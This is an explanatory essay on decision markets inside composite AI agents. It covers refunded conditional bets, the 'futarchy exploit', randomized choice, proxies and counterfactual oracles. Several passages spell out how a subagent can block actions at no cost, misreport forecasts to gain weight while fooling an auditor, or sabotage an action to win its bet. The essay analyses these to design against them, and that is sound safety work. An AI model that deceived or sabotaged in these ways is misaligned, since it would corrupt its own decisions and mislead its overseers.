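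The choice of action can itself reveal information. Suppose good loaves depend on fresh flour, and only A checks the flour. If A has the robot bake only when the flour is fresh, B will do badly by forecasting how baking usually turns out. B should treat the decision to bake as evidence that the flour is fresh. Critch's setting avoids this problem because the policy depends only on a history that the machine has recorded, and no party acts on private information. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues more generally that what an agent expects to happen if it takes an action should equal its expectation conditional on taking it. Otherwise, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that together guarantee it a loss. B's forecasts should therefore account for who chose the action and what they might know.

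Critch also leaves open whether the parties would report their beliefs honestly, since they might gain by exaggerating how much the machine's decisions matter to them.

### Choosing the exam

The earlier average of exactly 0.5 used the agent's own forecast of 0.7. If loaves actually turn out well 90% of the time, A's forecast is correct, and its weight does tend to rise when the robot bakes. Its average gain in log-odds per day is

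0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.37

The unit is the nat, one unit of natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.37 nats multiplies A's odds against B by about 1.44.

Now suppose that mending also succeeds 90% of the time, but B forecasts 0.9 and A forecasts 0.5. A loses 0.37 nats on each day that the robot mends clothes. The subagents are equally good forecasters overall because each understands one subject, but whoever picks the action decides which subject they are scored on.

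| Share of days spent baking | Average change in A's log-odds per day | Typical result from equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.37 | A has 99% of the weight after about 12 days |
| 75% | +0.18 | A has 99% after about 25 days |
| 60% | +0.07 | A has 99% after about 62 days |
| 50% | 0 | Neither has an advantage |
| 25% | −0.18 | B has 99% after about 25 days |

Subagent A can win with only partial control. If it can get the robot to bake on 60% of days rather than 50%, it will typically take over within about two months. If each subagent picks its own subject whenever it wins the lottery, the process has a tipping point like the rice habit's, but at a weight of one half.

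As with the leaking tap, A's gains from baking reflect real knowledge. The mistake is to treat A's record with bread as evidence about everything else. Once A has nearly all the weight, the agent believes mending fails half the time, although it fails only one time in ten.

A wouldn't necessarily know which action to steer toward. If it fully trusts its own forecasts, it thinks B is badly overconfident about mending and expects to gain 0.51 nats a day there, compared with 0.37 from baking, so it would choose mending and lose. To win by steering deliberately, a subagent therefore has to know where it is ignorant. But selection among many subagents has the same effect without this knowledge, because those that happen to favor actions they understand will gain weight.

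The agent's ordinary way of choosing can make this problem worse. Suppose it takes whichever action has the higher combined forecast of success, and baking and mending both start at 0.7. After one good loaf, the forecasts are 0.76 for baking and 0.64 for mending, so the robot bakes again. Unless a loaf fails early on, the robot may never mend anything, and A's poor forecast for mending will go untested. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* makes the general point that an agent can refute a belief about what an action would lead to only by taking the action. Choosing some actions at random is one way to make sure the agent tests such beliefs.

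Another partial remedy is to keep a separate weight for each kind of action, so that A's record with bread counts only toward baking. The designer then has to decide which actions belong together, and each weight is based on fewer bets. A could still choose what it bets on within a category by having the robot bake only the loaves it understands best.

### Bets on facts the action cannot touch

If subagents bet only on facts that the agent can't influence, they can't use the choice of action to steer the results or to select which bets are scored. But it is hard to find such facts that are also relevant to the decision. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose scoring forecasts of a proxy, which is something observable that correlates with how well an action would turn out.

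In one example, a company is deciding which of two product lines to put into production. It has a weak private signal about one line's chances, perhaps from a small market test, and it asks experts with signals of their own to forecast what its signal will show. The company pays the experts by Hanson's market scoring rule, then uses their final forecasts and its own signal to pick a line. Since the payments depend only on the signal, no expert can earn more by swaying the choice. The company can therefore always take the action that looks best, and doesn't have to take inferior ones sometimes to keep the experts honest.

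Wang and Pfeiffer tested this in a simulation in which each signal was favorable two thirds of the time if the action would succeed and one third of the time if it would fail. The forecasters and the company all learned from their rewards. With three forecasters, the forecasts settled after about 5 million steps, and the company then chose as well as a Bayesian calculation using every signal.

A company without its own signal can give one expert a share of its profit in return for a truthful signal, and have the other experts forecast that signal. Or it can ask two experts for their signals and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. Both methods fail if the experts who supply the signals collude with others. This is a serious risk in a composite agent, where one piece of code might both supply a signal and bet on it.

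For the household robot, the owner could make a test roll and a sample stitch every morning, whatever the robot does later that day. A and B would then bet on both results every day. A would gain on the roll what it lost on the stitch, and neither would pull ahead, which is right because each understands only one of the two subjects.

The cost depends on how closely the proxy tracks the result. Suppose the proxy matches the real result with probability r, whether that result is good or bad. A subagent that gives success a probability of p should then forecast a favorable proxy with probability

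0.5 + (2r − 1) × (p − 0.5)

A weaker proxy pulls every forecast toward 0.5, which makes good and bad forecasters harder to tell apart. The table shows how fast A would gain weight if the subagents bet on baking alone.

| Chance that the proxy matches the result | A's forecast of the proxy | A's gain per day, in nats | Days until A has 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.37 | about 12 |
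| 90% | 0.82 | 0.22 | about 21 |
| 67% | 0.63 | 0.036 | about 130 |
| 55% | 0.54 | 0.003 | about 1,400 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | never |

A proxy as accurate as the signals in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation provides about a tenth of the evidence that real results would. This may be acceptable for an agent that makes thousands of similar decisions, but not for one that makes a few large ones. Facts that subagents can't steer at all, such as tomorrow's weather, tend to be near the bottom of the table, because skill at forecasting them is weak evidence that a subagent understands bread.

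A proxy can also be systematically wrong. If test rolls rise well in a small tin even when the dough is too wet for a full loaf, a subagent gains weight by knowing about the tin's effect. Another subagent that knows the loaf will collapse gains nothing from this knowledge, and loses weight if it predicts that the roll will collapse too. More data won't correct this, because the scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of the roll rather than the loaf.

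The agent also has to learn how the proxy relates to real results. In the simulation, the company learned this from the outcomes of its actions, which it picked partly at random while learning. If a subagent can influence which actions the agent tries during this period, it can influence what the agent learns about the proxy.

Finally, the subagents must not be able to influence the proxy. If the robot, rather than the owner, made the test roll, A could bet that the roll would fail and then win by leaving out the yeast.

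## How refunded bets let a subagent block an action at no cost

Conditional bets have a loophole because the agent refunds them whenever it takes a different action. A subagent can forecast that an action will go badly. If the agent avoids the action because of that forecast, the subagent gets its stake back and nobody finds out whether the forecast was true.

Suppose the household robot has to get a stain out of a carpet. Steam works 80% of the time and a brush works 70% of the time. All the subagents know this, and the robot uses whichever method has the higher combined forecast. Subagent A would rather the robot never used steam, so it forecasts 0.01 for steam and an honest 0.7 for the brush. If A's weight is w, the combined forecast for steam is

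0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.01 × w

If w is more than about 0.13, this is below 0.7 and the robot uses the brush. A gets back its stake on steam, and it neither gains nor loses on the brush because its forecast matches everyone else's. Its weight is unchanged, so it can do the same thing tomorrow.

| Chance that steam works | Chance that the brush works | Weight A needs to block steam | Loss in the chance of success |
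|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 0.013 | 1 point |
| 80% | 70% | 0.13 | 10 points |
| 80% | 50% | 0.38 | 30 points |
| 80% | 20% | 0.76 | 60 points |

A needs more weight to do more harm. But A never loses weight by blocking steam, so it can do the same harm at every decision.

A avoids losing weight for its false forecast only if the forecast blocks steam. If A's weight is 0.1, the combined forecast for steam stays at 0.72 and the robot uses steam. When the stain comes out, A's weight falls to 0.0014. A subagent with more weight can take less risk, because it can block steam with a less extreme forecast. At a weight of 0.3, a forecast of 0.45 is enough, and it looks like ordinary pessimism.

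Because of the refund, accurate warnings also earn nothing. If steam really would ruin the carpet, a subagent that persuades the robot not to use it only gets its stake back. True and false warnings leave the same record, so the agent can't use the results of past bets to tell them apart. A subagent that sincerely but wrongly believes steam is harmful will block it as effectively as one that lies, and will never lose weight for being wrong.

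### The agent that never takes the 10

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that a single trader can block an action forever. The agent in the example gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and refines them over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced these programs. The probabilities act as share prices, and the defining condition is roughly that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. This summary of the condition comes from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017).

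In each round the agent takes either 5, for a utility of 0.5, or 10, for a utility of 1. The agent looks up the market's expected utility for each choice, conditional on making it. It takes 5 if 5 has the higher expected utility, and otherwise it takes 10. Ideally, the agent would learn to take 10.

Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor for which the agent learns to take 5 instead of 10. One trader starts with most of the wealth and uses it to make conditional bets that hold the expected utility of taking 5 at about 0.5 and that of taking 10 at about 0. The agent therefore takes 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets on 5 were accurate and its bets on 10 are refunded, so it has all its money to make the same bets in the next round.

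Other traders may know that 10 is worth 1, but they don't have enough money to move the price. In an ordinary market they would profit by buying the underpriced shares, and the error would shrink as their wealth grew. Here their bets are refunded too, so nobody can profit by correcting the false price, and it therefore doesn't violate the defining condition of a logical inductor.

Garrabrant often calls this problem "the futarchy exploit", because government by decision markets would have the same problem. A rich speculator could bet that a policy would end in disaster. The policy's price would fall, the government would drop it, and the speculator would get the money back and could use it to bet against the next policy.

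The construction shows that a logical inductor can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that a typical one will. A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is representative of the underlying difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the behavior of logical inductors is hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but calls this a difficult question. In a composite agent with only a few subagents, it isn't extreme to assume that one of them holds most of the wealth. If the agent's forecast is a weighted average of its subagents' forecasts, as with Kelly bettors, a subagent with just over half the weight can keep the agent from taking the 10.

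The same commenter suggested adding wealthy traders before each decision to bet on every action, so that the market always gave every action at least a small probability. Eisenstat answered that this wouldn't cost the blocking trader anything, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that.

Eisenstat also pointed out a fix for this example. The agent's utility is defined as the amount divided by ten, so one can prove that taking 10 yields a utility of 1. If the market must give probability 1 to anything provable and keep its prices logically consistent, it must give probability 0 to the agent taking 10 and getting nothing, however much money a trader spends on that outcome. As long as taking 10 has nonzero probability, its expected utility is 1, and the agent takes it.

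The repair requires the agent to know about untaken actions from some source other than experience. Eisenstat noted that the example is only an illustration, and that the more interesting decisions are those where the agent can't prove what its actions would lead to and has to generalize from experience. The household robot faces such a decision, since it can't prove that steam removes stains.

Proofs can produce the same failure. Garrabrant compares the false price of 10 to "spurious counterfactuals", which arise in agents that choose by proving what would follow from each action. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if an agent is not going to take the 10, the statement "if it takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true. An agent that relied on this statement would decline the 10, which would keep the statement true.

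### Blocking one action to be paid for another

The trader in Garrabrant's example keeps its wealth but doesn't add to it. A subagent can also use the loophole to gain weight, by blocking an action on which it can't earn anything so that the agent takes one on which it can.

Chen and colleagues show how refunded bets let a subagent block an action at no cost, using the example of a manager hiring a software developer. Suppose the market gives Ines a 60% chance of finishing on time and Jon an 80% chance. The last expert to trade knows something about Ines that the market doesn't, and believes the true figures are 70% for Ines and 80% for Jon.

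If the expert is honest, it raises Ines's price to 0.7 and leaves Jon's at 0.8, so the manager hires Jon. The expert's bet on Ines doesn't count, and the expert hasn't improved the forecast for Jon, so it earns nothing.

The expert could instead report 0.65 for Jon. The manager would then hire Ines, and the expert's improvement from 0.6 to 0.7 would count. Under Hanson's market scoring rule with the logarithmic score, the expert expects to earn

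0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4) = 0.022

The manager's chance of getting the project finished on time falls from 80% to 70%. This can happen even if the expert is only trying to get a good score and doesn't care who gets the job.

If a composite agent faced the same kind of choice a hundred times and a subagent gained 0.022 each time, the subagent's odds against a rival that kept forecasting 0.6 would typically grow almost ninefold. Its forecasts for the people the agent hired would all have been honest and better than its rival's, so an auditor who checked only the bets that weren't refunded would find an excellent record.

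The expert can do this without losing anything because it trades last. If another expert with the same beliefs traded afterward, it could move Jon's price back to 0.8. The manager would then hire Jon, and the first expert would lose 0.054 on average for its false report of 0.65. So reporting 0.65 is profitable only if the chance that nobody will correct it is above about 71%. For a report of 0.69, which is also enough to get Ines hired, the threshold is about 59%. A designer can make lying riskier by leaving subagents unsure who will trade last, though the trader in Garrabrant's example didn't need to trade last because it had most of the money.

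Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give a more perverse case in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market puts the chance of a profit at two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. This information is valuable because it would stop the company from making the worse investment. But if the expert reports it honestly, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing.

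The expert is paid for knowing that solar is a poor investment only if the company invests in solar. It can make the company do so by reporting one third for solar and zero for wind. It then expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score, another strictly proper rule.

### When the agent takes the best-looking action

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalized this problem in their 2010 paper "Decision Rules and Decision Markets". They studied the most natural decision rule, which is to take the action with the best forecast. They considered a single expert, whose payment depends on its own score and not on how much it improves a market price.

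In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) retells their example, in which one action has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%. If an expert reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes the better action, and the expert's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the expert instead reports 20% for the better action, the decision maker takes the worse one, and the expert's expected score rises to −0.56. The expert prefers the worse action because its result is easier to predict.

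Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the formula doesn't help as long as the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it doesn't depend on which outcome the decision maker prefers. With two outcomes, the reason is fairly simple:

1. Under a symmetric rule, an expert who honestly forecasts 25% expects the same score as one who honestly forecasts 75%.
2. Under a strictly proper rule, information is valuable. An expert who will learn whether the chance is 25% or 75% must expect a better score than one who knows only that it averages 50%.
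3. An honest forecast of 25% therefore has a higher expected score than an honest forecast of 50%, and the expert will steer the decision maker toward the worse action.

With one expert, an asymmetric rule can solve the problem. Suppose the expert scores 2p − p² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is its forecast of success. The expert still maximizes its expected score by forecasting honestly for whichever action the decision maker takes, and that expected score is the square of the true chance of success. If the better action has a 50% chance and the worse one 25%, the expert expects 0.25 from the better action and 0.0625 from the worse one, so it wants the decision maker to take the better one. Chen and colleagues show that payments can get a single expert to reveal the best action for a broad class of preferences, including those of anyone who maximizes an expected value.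 But the designer has to state those preferences in the scoring rule, and Hudson objects that this is notoriously hard for a powerful AI system.

The solution doesn't work in a market. A market pays experts for improving its forecast, and under the same asymmetric rule the expected payment is the square of the correction. The hiring expert would expect to earn 0.1² = 0.01 if the manager hired Ines and nothing if the manager hired Jon, so it would still lie about Jon. A composite agent that moves weight between subagents has the same problem, because a subagent gains weight only by forecasting better than the others.

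*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* credits Othman and Sandholm with showing that no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy in a decision market where the decision maker takes the best-looking action, even for experts who care only about their current forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites this result in arguing that such markets are generally hard to use for real decisions, since a fully informed trader who doesn't care about the outcome may still profit by causing a worse choice.

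### Setting experts with the same knowledge against each other

Hudson found that a decision maker can always take the best action and still get honest forecasts of its outcome by using a symmetric rule and at least two experts. Each expert's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. If one expert steers the decision maker toward a more predictable action, everyone's score improves equally and nobody's reward increases.

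In the main version of the scheme, the decision maker judges each action by the best forecast any expert gives it, a rule Hudson calls optimistic. Suppose two experts know that the true chances are 70% for Ines and 80% for Jon. If one reports 65% for Jon and the other is honest, the manager still hires Jon, and the dishonest expert loses 0.054 to its rival on average. If both report 65%, the manager hires Ines, but either expert could then gain 0.054 by telling the truth about Jon. The only stable result is for both to be honest about Jon and for the manager to hire him.

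Hudson also tested the idea in a toy environment, where training on the zero-sum objective improved prediction accuracy and the decision maker's results. The training could also remove manipulative behavior that models had learned earlier.

The proof assumes that all the experts know the truth. Without this assumption, an expert can again gain by lying. Suppose the rival believes that Ines has a 60% chance, and the manager averages the two experts' forecasts, which Hudson shows also works for two experts with the same knowledge. The better-informed expert can report 0.49 for Jon. Jon's average is then 0.645 and Ines's is 0.65, so the manager hires Ines and the expert expects to gain 0.022, as before.

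An optimistic manager would ignore the low forecast for Jon, but the expert could exaggerate about Ines instead. If the rival gives Ines a 50% chance, the expert can report 81%, get her hired, and still expect to gain 0.047, because its report is closer to the truth than the rival's.

This is a serious limitation for a composite agent, which uses bets because its subagents know different things. A designer could run two copies of each subagent and score them against each other. The copies would have the same knowledge, so if they didn't cooperate, neither could gain by lying about the best action. But one copy's gains would be the other's losses, so the pair's total weight would never change and the agent wouldn't learn which pair to trust.

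### Why every action needs some chance

Chen and colleagues extend Othman and Sandholm's result to any decision rule that can give an action zero probability. They prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if its decision rule has full support, which means that every available action has a probability above zero whatever the final forecasts are. A market is strictly proper if an expert can maximize its expected payment only by reporting its true beliefs about every action, whatever the other experts report.

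To prove this, suppose that some set of final forecasts makes the manager certain to hire Jon. Imagine two experts who both give Jon an 80% chance of finishing on time, but one gives Ines 70% and the other gives her 10%. An expert's payment can depend only on the forecasts, the manager's decision rule, whom the manager hires and how that person does. The manager hires Jon, and the experts agree about Jon, so any given report has the same expected payment for both of them. The same report is therefore best for both. But strict properness requires one expert's best report to give Ines 70% and the other's to give her 10%, which is impossible.

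The argument holds for any payment formula, so a designer can't avoid the problem by choosing a different one. Larger stakes or harsher penalties for errors don't help either, because neither applies when the agent doesn't take the action.

The theorem still allows weaker schemes. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed payment never gives anyone a reason to lie, although it gives no reason to be accurate either. Hudson's mechanism is consistent with the theorem because honesty has to be stable only among experts who all know the truth, whereas Chen and colleagues require it to be best for an expert with any beliefs, whatever the final forecasts turn out to be.

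A designer should therefore check whether the agent could ever be certain not to take some action. An agent that always takes the best-looking action fails this test. A lottery that lets one subagent choose, like the one that decided dinner, may also fail, because an action that no subagent would choose has no chance of being taken. Full support is also enough to make honest forecasts possible, provided that the agent pays more for forecasts about actions it was unlikely to take.

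## Choosing some actions at random so that every bet can be tested

A false forecast goes unpenalized only if the agent is certain not to take the action it is about. Chen and colleagues remove this certainty by having the decision maker take every action with some probability. They also change the payments, so that the decision maker computes the usual score for each forecast about the action it took, then divides that score by the probability it had given the action.

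In the hiring example, the manager could hire the developer with the higher final price 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Forecasts about the developer who is hired would then earn about 1.05 times the usual score if it is the first, and 20 times if it is the second.

### Why the probabilities cancel

An expert's average payment is the sum, over all the actions, of

probability of the action × (expected improvement in the forecast ÷ probability of the action)

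The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the expected improvements for Ines and Jon. If the manager becomes half as likely to hire Ines, forecasts about her count half as often but for twice as much. An expert can still sway the choice, but its average payment is the same whichever developer it makes more likely to be hired. Chen and colleagues show that, for an expert who cares only about the average payment, this is equivalent to betting on each action in a separate ordinary market where every result becomes known.

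The market gave Ines a 60% chance of finishing on time and Jon an 80% chance. The last expert agreed about Jon but believed Ines's chance was 70%. The expert could profit by falsely reporting 65% for Jon. The table shows the expert's average payments under the new rule.

| Report for Jon | Manager's likely choice | Average from Ines's market | Average from Jon's market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
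| 80% (honest) | Jon | 0.0216 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 65% (false) | Ines | 0.0216 | −0.0542 | −0.033 |

The false report used to earn 0.022 because the manager refunded the bet on Jon. Now the manager still hires Jon 5% of the time, and when that happens the bet counts twenty times as much.

If the manager paid ordinary scores, without the division, a report just below 70% for Jon would remain profitable unless the manager hired the less promising developer at least 31% of the time. With the division, hiring that developer 5% of the time is enough. This lowers the manager's chance of getting the project finished on time by only half a percentage point, while the lie lowered it by ten points.

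The division also prevents a subagent from gaining weight by choosing which subject the agent scores. When A understood baking and B understood mending, A could win by having the robot bake more often. If the robot bakes with 75% probability, each baking day now counts 1.33 times and each mending day 4 times, so A's gains from baking and losses from mending balance on average. B is also protected if only A checks the flour and makes baking more likely when it is fresh. Days when the robot bakes with stale flour are rarer but count more, so B can forecast how baking would turn out if the robot did it every day.

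The cancellation doesn't apply to influence over how an action turns out. A subagent that predicts a repair will fail and then botches the repair still wins its bet, and it wins twenty times as much if the robot had only a 5% chance of attempting the repair.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes random choice with this correction as what restores honest incentives when forecasts drive a decision. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists random choice among the main ways around the problem, along with proxies and compensation rules.

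In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) tested whether simple learning programs would become honest under such a rule. Between 3 and 15 of these programs each drew one ball from one of two urns, then reported in turn how likely each urn was to be the kind the decision maker wanted. The decision maker chose the urn rated more likely 90% of the time and divided each score by the probability of the choice it had made. The final forecasts came close to those of a Bayesian calculation that used every ball, and the decision maker did worse than that calculation only because of its random choices.

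When the decision maker always took the better-looking urn, a single forecaster still often learned to be honest. But sometimes it learned to understate the chances of the urn it hadn't sampled, though only after drawing a favorable ball from the other urn. After an unfavorable ball, only a much larger lie would have changed the choice. The learning method improved reports in small steps, and each step toward that lie would have left the forecaster worse off until the lie was large enough.

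With three forecasters, the first exaggerated the chances of both urns and the other two corrected the exaggeration. The final forecasts were about as accurate as under the random rule, but the first forecaster collected a much larger share of the rewards. In a composite agent, those rewards would serve as weight, so a subagent could gain influence just by reporting first.

### The price of rare tests

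How often the manager hires the less promising developer affects the individual payments but not the average payment. The honest expert improved only the forecast for Ines, so it wins or loses only if the manager hires her.

| Chance of hiring Ines | Expert's gain if she finishes on time | Expert's loss if she doesn't | Chance of that loss | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.58 | 15% | 0.022 |
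| 5% | 3.1 | 5.8 | 1.5% | 0.022 |
| 1% | 15 | 29 | 0.3% | 0.022 |
| 0.1% | 154 | 288 | 0.03% | 0.022 |

A cautious expert may decline to bet on these terms, although the proof assumes that it will accept. The manager is also at risk, because the expert's gains come out of the manager's budget. Chen and colleagues prove that if the probability of any action can come arbitrarily close to zero, the manager's worst-case loss in a strictly proper market has no upper limit. Under mild conditions, another scoring formula wouldn't help, because payments in every strictly proper market vary inversely with the probability of the action.

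Their solution starts from a budget. For each action, the manager divides the largest ordinary payment it could owe by the budget to get the lowest probability it can afford to give that action. Suppose both markets opened at 50% and closed at 70% for Ines and 80% for Jon. The largest ordinary payments are ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) = 0.34 for Ines and ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.47 for Jon. With a budget of 10, the manager must give Ines at least 3.4% and Jon at least 4.7%. It can give the remaining 92% to Jon, who then gets the job almost 97% of the time. With a budget of 0.5, the minimum probabilities would add up to 161%, so the manager can't afford any rule.

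In a composite agent, the drawback is that weights swing wildly, because dividing a score by 5% has the same effect as applying the weight update twenty times. Subagent A, for example, blocked steam by giving it a 1% chance of removing a stain, when its rivals correctly gave it 80%. If the robot now uses steam on 5% of stains, A loses 3.2 nats per stain on average, so it is now penalized for blocking. But A can expect to block steam about 19 times before the first test, and steam has a one-in-five chance of failing that test. If it fails, A's odds rise almost fivefold twenty times over, which gives A practically all the weight even though it misreported steam's chances. A would lose that weight the next time the robot used steam and it worked, but it could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

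The designer could divide every score by 20 without changing the incentives. A failure of steam would then multiply A's odds by about 5, and a success would divide them by 80. But results of the usual action would count only about a nineteenth as much as before. If a subagent's better forecasts of that action would have earned it 99% of the weight in 12 days, it would now need about eight months.

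### Paying in advance

A different party can also bear the costs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a version in which traders buy shares. A winning share pays 1 divided by the probability of the action taken, and every other share pays nothing. The market doesn't refund shares in untaken actions. For example, a trader might pay 0.6 for a share that Ines will finish on time. If the manager had a 5% chance of hiring her, the share pays 1 / 0.05 = 20 when she is hired and finishes on time. A trader who believes she has a 70% chance of finishing on time if hired expects the share to pay 0.05 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.7.

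Wang and Pfeiffer prove that forecasters expect the same profit in this market as they would from the corresponding scores. Forecasters can also never lose more than they paid, however unlikely the action was. But whoever runs the market can't know its maximum loss in advance. A trader can buy one share that Ines will finish on time and one that she won't. The pair costs 1, doesn't move the price, and pays 20 if the manager hires Ines and nothing otherwise. If a trader bought a thousand pairs and the manager hired Ines, the market would owe 20,000.

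Outside insurers could take on this risk by selling the same kind of lottery ticket, probably for a fee. A composite agent usually has no outside insurers, and its weights must add up to 1, so it would have to limit how many shares its subagents can hold. If each winning share on an action with a 5% chance of being chosen is worth 20 units of weight, the subagents can hold at most 0.05 of a share in total.

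### When a random action is dangerous

Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who promises to hire the slower developer now and then isn't credible, because managers prefer faster developers. They think practical decision markets will probably need a more credible design. If the manager promises a 5% chance of hiring the less promising developer but does so only 1% of the time, and experts know it, the false report about Jon earns 0.012 on average, while an honest report earns 0.004.

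A program's designer is in a better position than a manager, because the designer can build the lottery into the code and knows the exact probabilities. But this works only if the subagents can't use their weight to overrule the lottery when they dislike the result.

Random choice is easiest to accept when a poor choice does little harm. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024) reports a market in which 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published findings would hold up. The researchers had announced that they would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. In the top group, 83% of the findings held up, compared with 33% in the bottom group. Repeating a randomly chosen study might waste money, but it is unlikely to do worse harm.

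A household robot can do worse harm. If it makes 50 decisions a day, each with an option as bad as leaving the stove unattended, and it chooses that option with a probability of 0.1%, it will do so about once every 20 days. Lowering the probability makes the payments larger and the evidence scarcer. Hudson points out that training an AI system with such a scheme requires arbitrarily large amounts of data if the probabilities are arbitrarily small.

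The designer could instead remove dangerous actions from the list of options. But if the subagents' forecasts determine what counts as dangerous, A can again block steam without losing anything, by claiming that steam would set the house on fire. The list therefore has to come from outside the betting, for example from the designer or from a series of tests in a simulator.

Hudson's own answer uses experts whose rewards add up to zero. Under some conditions on the decision rule, the decision maker then needs to randomize only among actions it would be willing to risk if it knew the truth. Experts still have a strict incentive to be honest about every action that might be chosen. Like Hudson's other results, this assumes that all the experts have the same information.

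### When a random action is misleading

An action taken at random may also turn out differently from the same action taken on purpose. In Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between taking 5 and taking 10. It can explore by taking any action to which its market gives a probability below some small threshold. The trader who kept it from taking the 10 can no longer prevent this, because that trader's false bets now sometimes count, and the agent learns to take the 10 almost every time.

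Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of 100 times the probability its market assigns to it taking 5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about someone whose reward depends on what a predictor expected them to do. Say the agent explores 1% of the time.

| Agent's habit | Reward for taking 5 | Reward for taking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes 5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Usually takes 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

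Whatever its habit, the agent finds that 10 pays better than 5, so it settles on 10 and receives 11, when sticking to 5 would have earned it 104. From its random choices, the agent correctly learned what taking the 10 was worth while the market predicted it would take 5, but the 10 lost that value once the agent took it habitually.

Something similar happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict and copy the agent's move. A random defection benefits the agent because the opponent didn't foresee it. So the agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects too.

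The problem disappears if the predictor can foresee when the agent will explore. Taking 5 at random then earns 105 and taking 10 at random earns only 10, so the agent learns to take 5. But subagents with the same foresight could lie whenever they knew that no test was coming. The designer would need random draws that the agent's partners and opponents can foresee but its own subagents can't, which seems hard to arrange.

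For many decisions this doesn't matter. Steam affects a carpet the same way whatever the robot's reason for using it. A designer should worry mainly about decisions where people or other machines respond to what they expect the agent to do. For example, a shop might give the robot a discount because it expects regular business. The robot would keep the discount after one random visit to a rival shop, but would lose it if it made a habit of going there.

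### Putting weight behind actions instead of forecasts

In another approach, subagents stake weight on the actions themselves. One proposal is modeled on EXP3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices in which the agent sees only the result of the option it picked. The agent takes each action with a probability equal to the share of weight behind it. If the action does worse than the best possible result, its backers lose weight to the backers of the other actions.

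Suppose A puts its weight of 0.3 behind the brush and the other subagents put 0.7 behind steam, so the robot uses the brush with probability 0.3 and steam with probability 0.7. When a method fails, its backers give the other side an amount equal to a tenth of the other side's weight. A therefore loses 0.07 when the robot uses the brush and it fails, and gains 0.03 when the robot uses steam and it fails. The brush fails 30% of the time and steam 20%, so A loses an average of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.0063 per stain and gains 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.0042. Weight drifts toward steam, the more reliable method.

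A subagent can no longer predict a disaster and have its bet refunded. To keep the robot from using steam, it has to back the brush with some of its weight, and it loses part of that weight whenever the robot uses the brush and fails. Its influence is also proportional to the weight it bets. A weight of 0.13 was enough to block steam completely when the robot chose the method with the best forecast, but here it would get the robot to use the brush on only 13% of stains.

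The disadvantage is noise, since Steam's backers lose weight on 14% of stains even though they are right. If an unpopular action fails, its backers lose a large fraction of their stake, so the heavy penalties for rare actions return in another form. The agent also keeps choosing the worse method until the weight has moved. A subagent could still profit by botching an action that its rivals backed.

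Forecasts of each action's result make better use of the evidence, but choosing whichever action has the best forecast comes with no guarantee. The proposal therefore runs both markets in parallel, using the EXP3-style market to choose actions and the decision markets only to reduce noise. It is still a sketch, and the claim that it would be close to optimal is a conjecture.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

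A designer can also keep a forecast from influencing its own result by scoring it only when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. They call their design a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it.
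2. Usually the draw doesn't hide the answer. The oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the value it expects in that case, and it would gain nothing by manipulating readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the consequences of a published answer have no effect on the oracle's reward.

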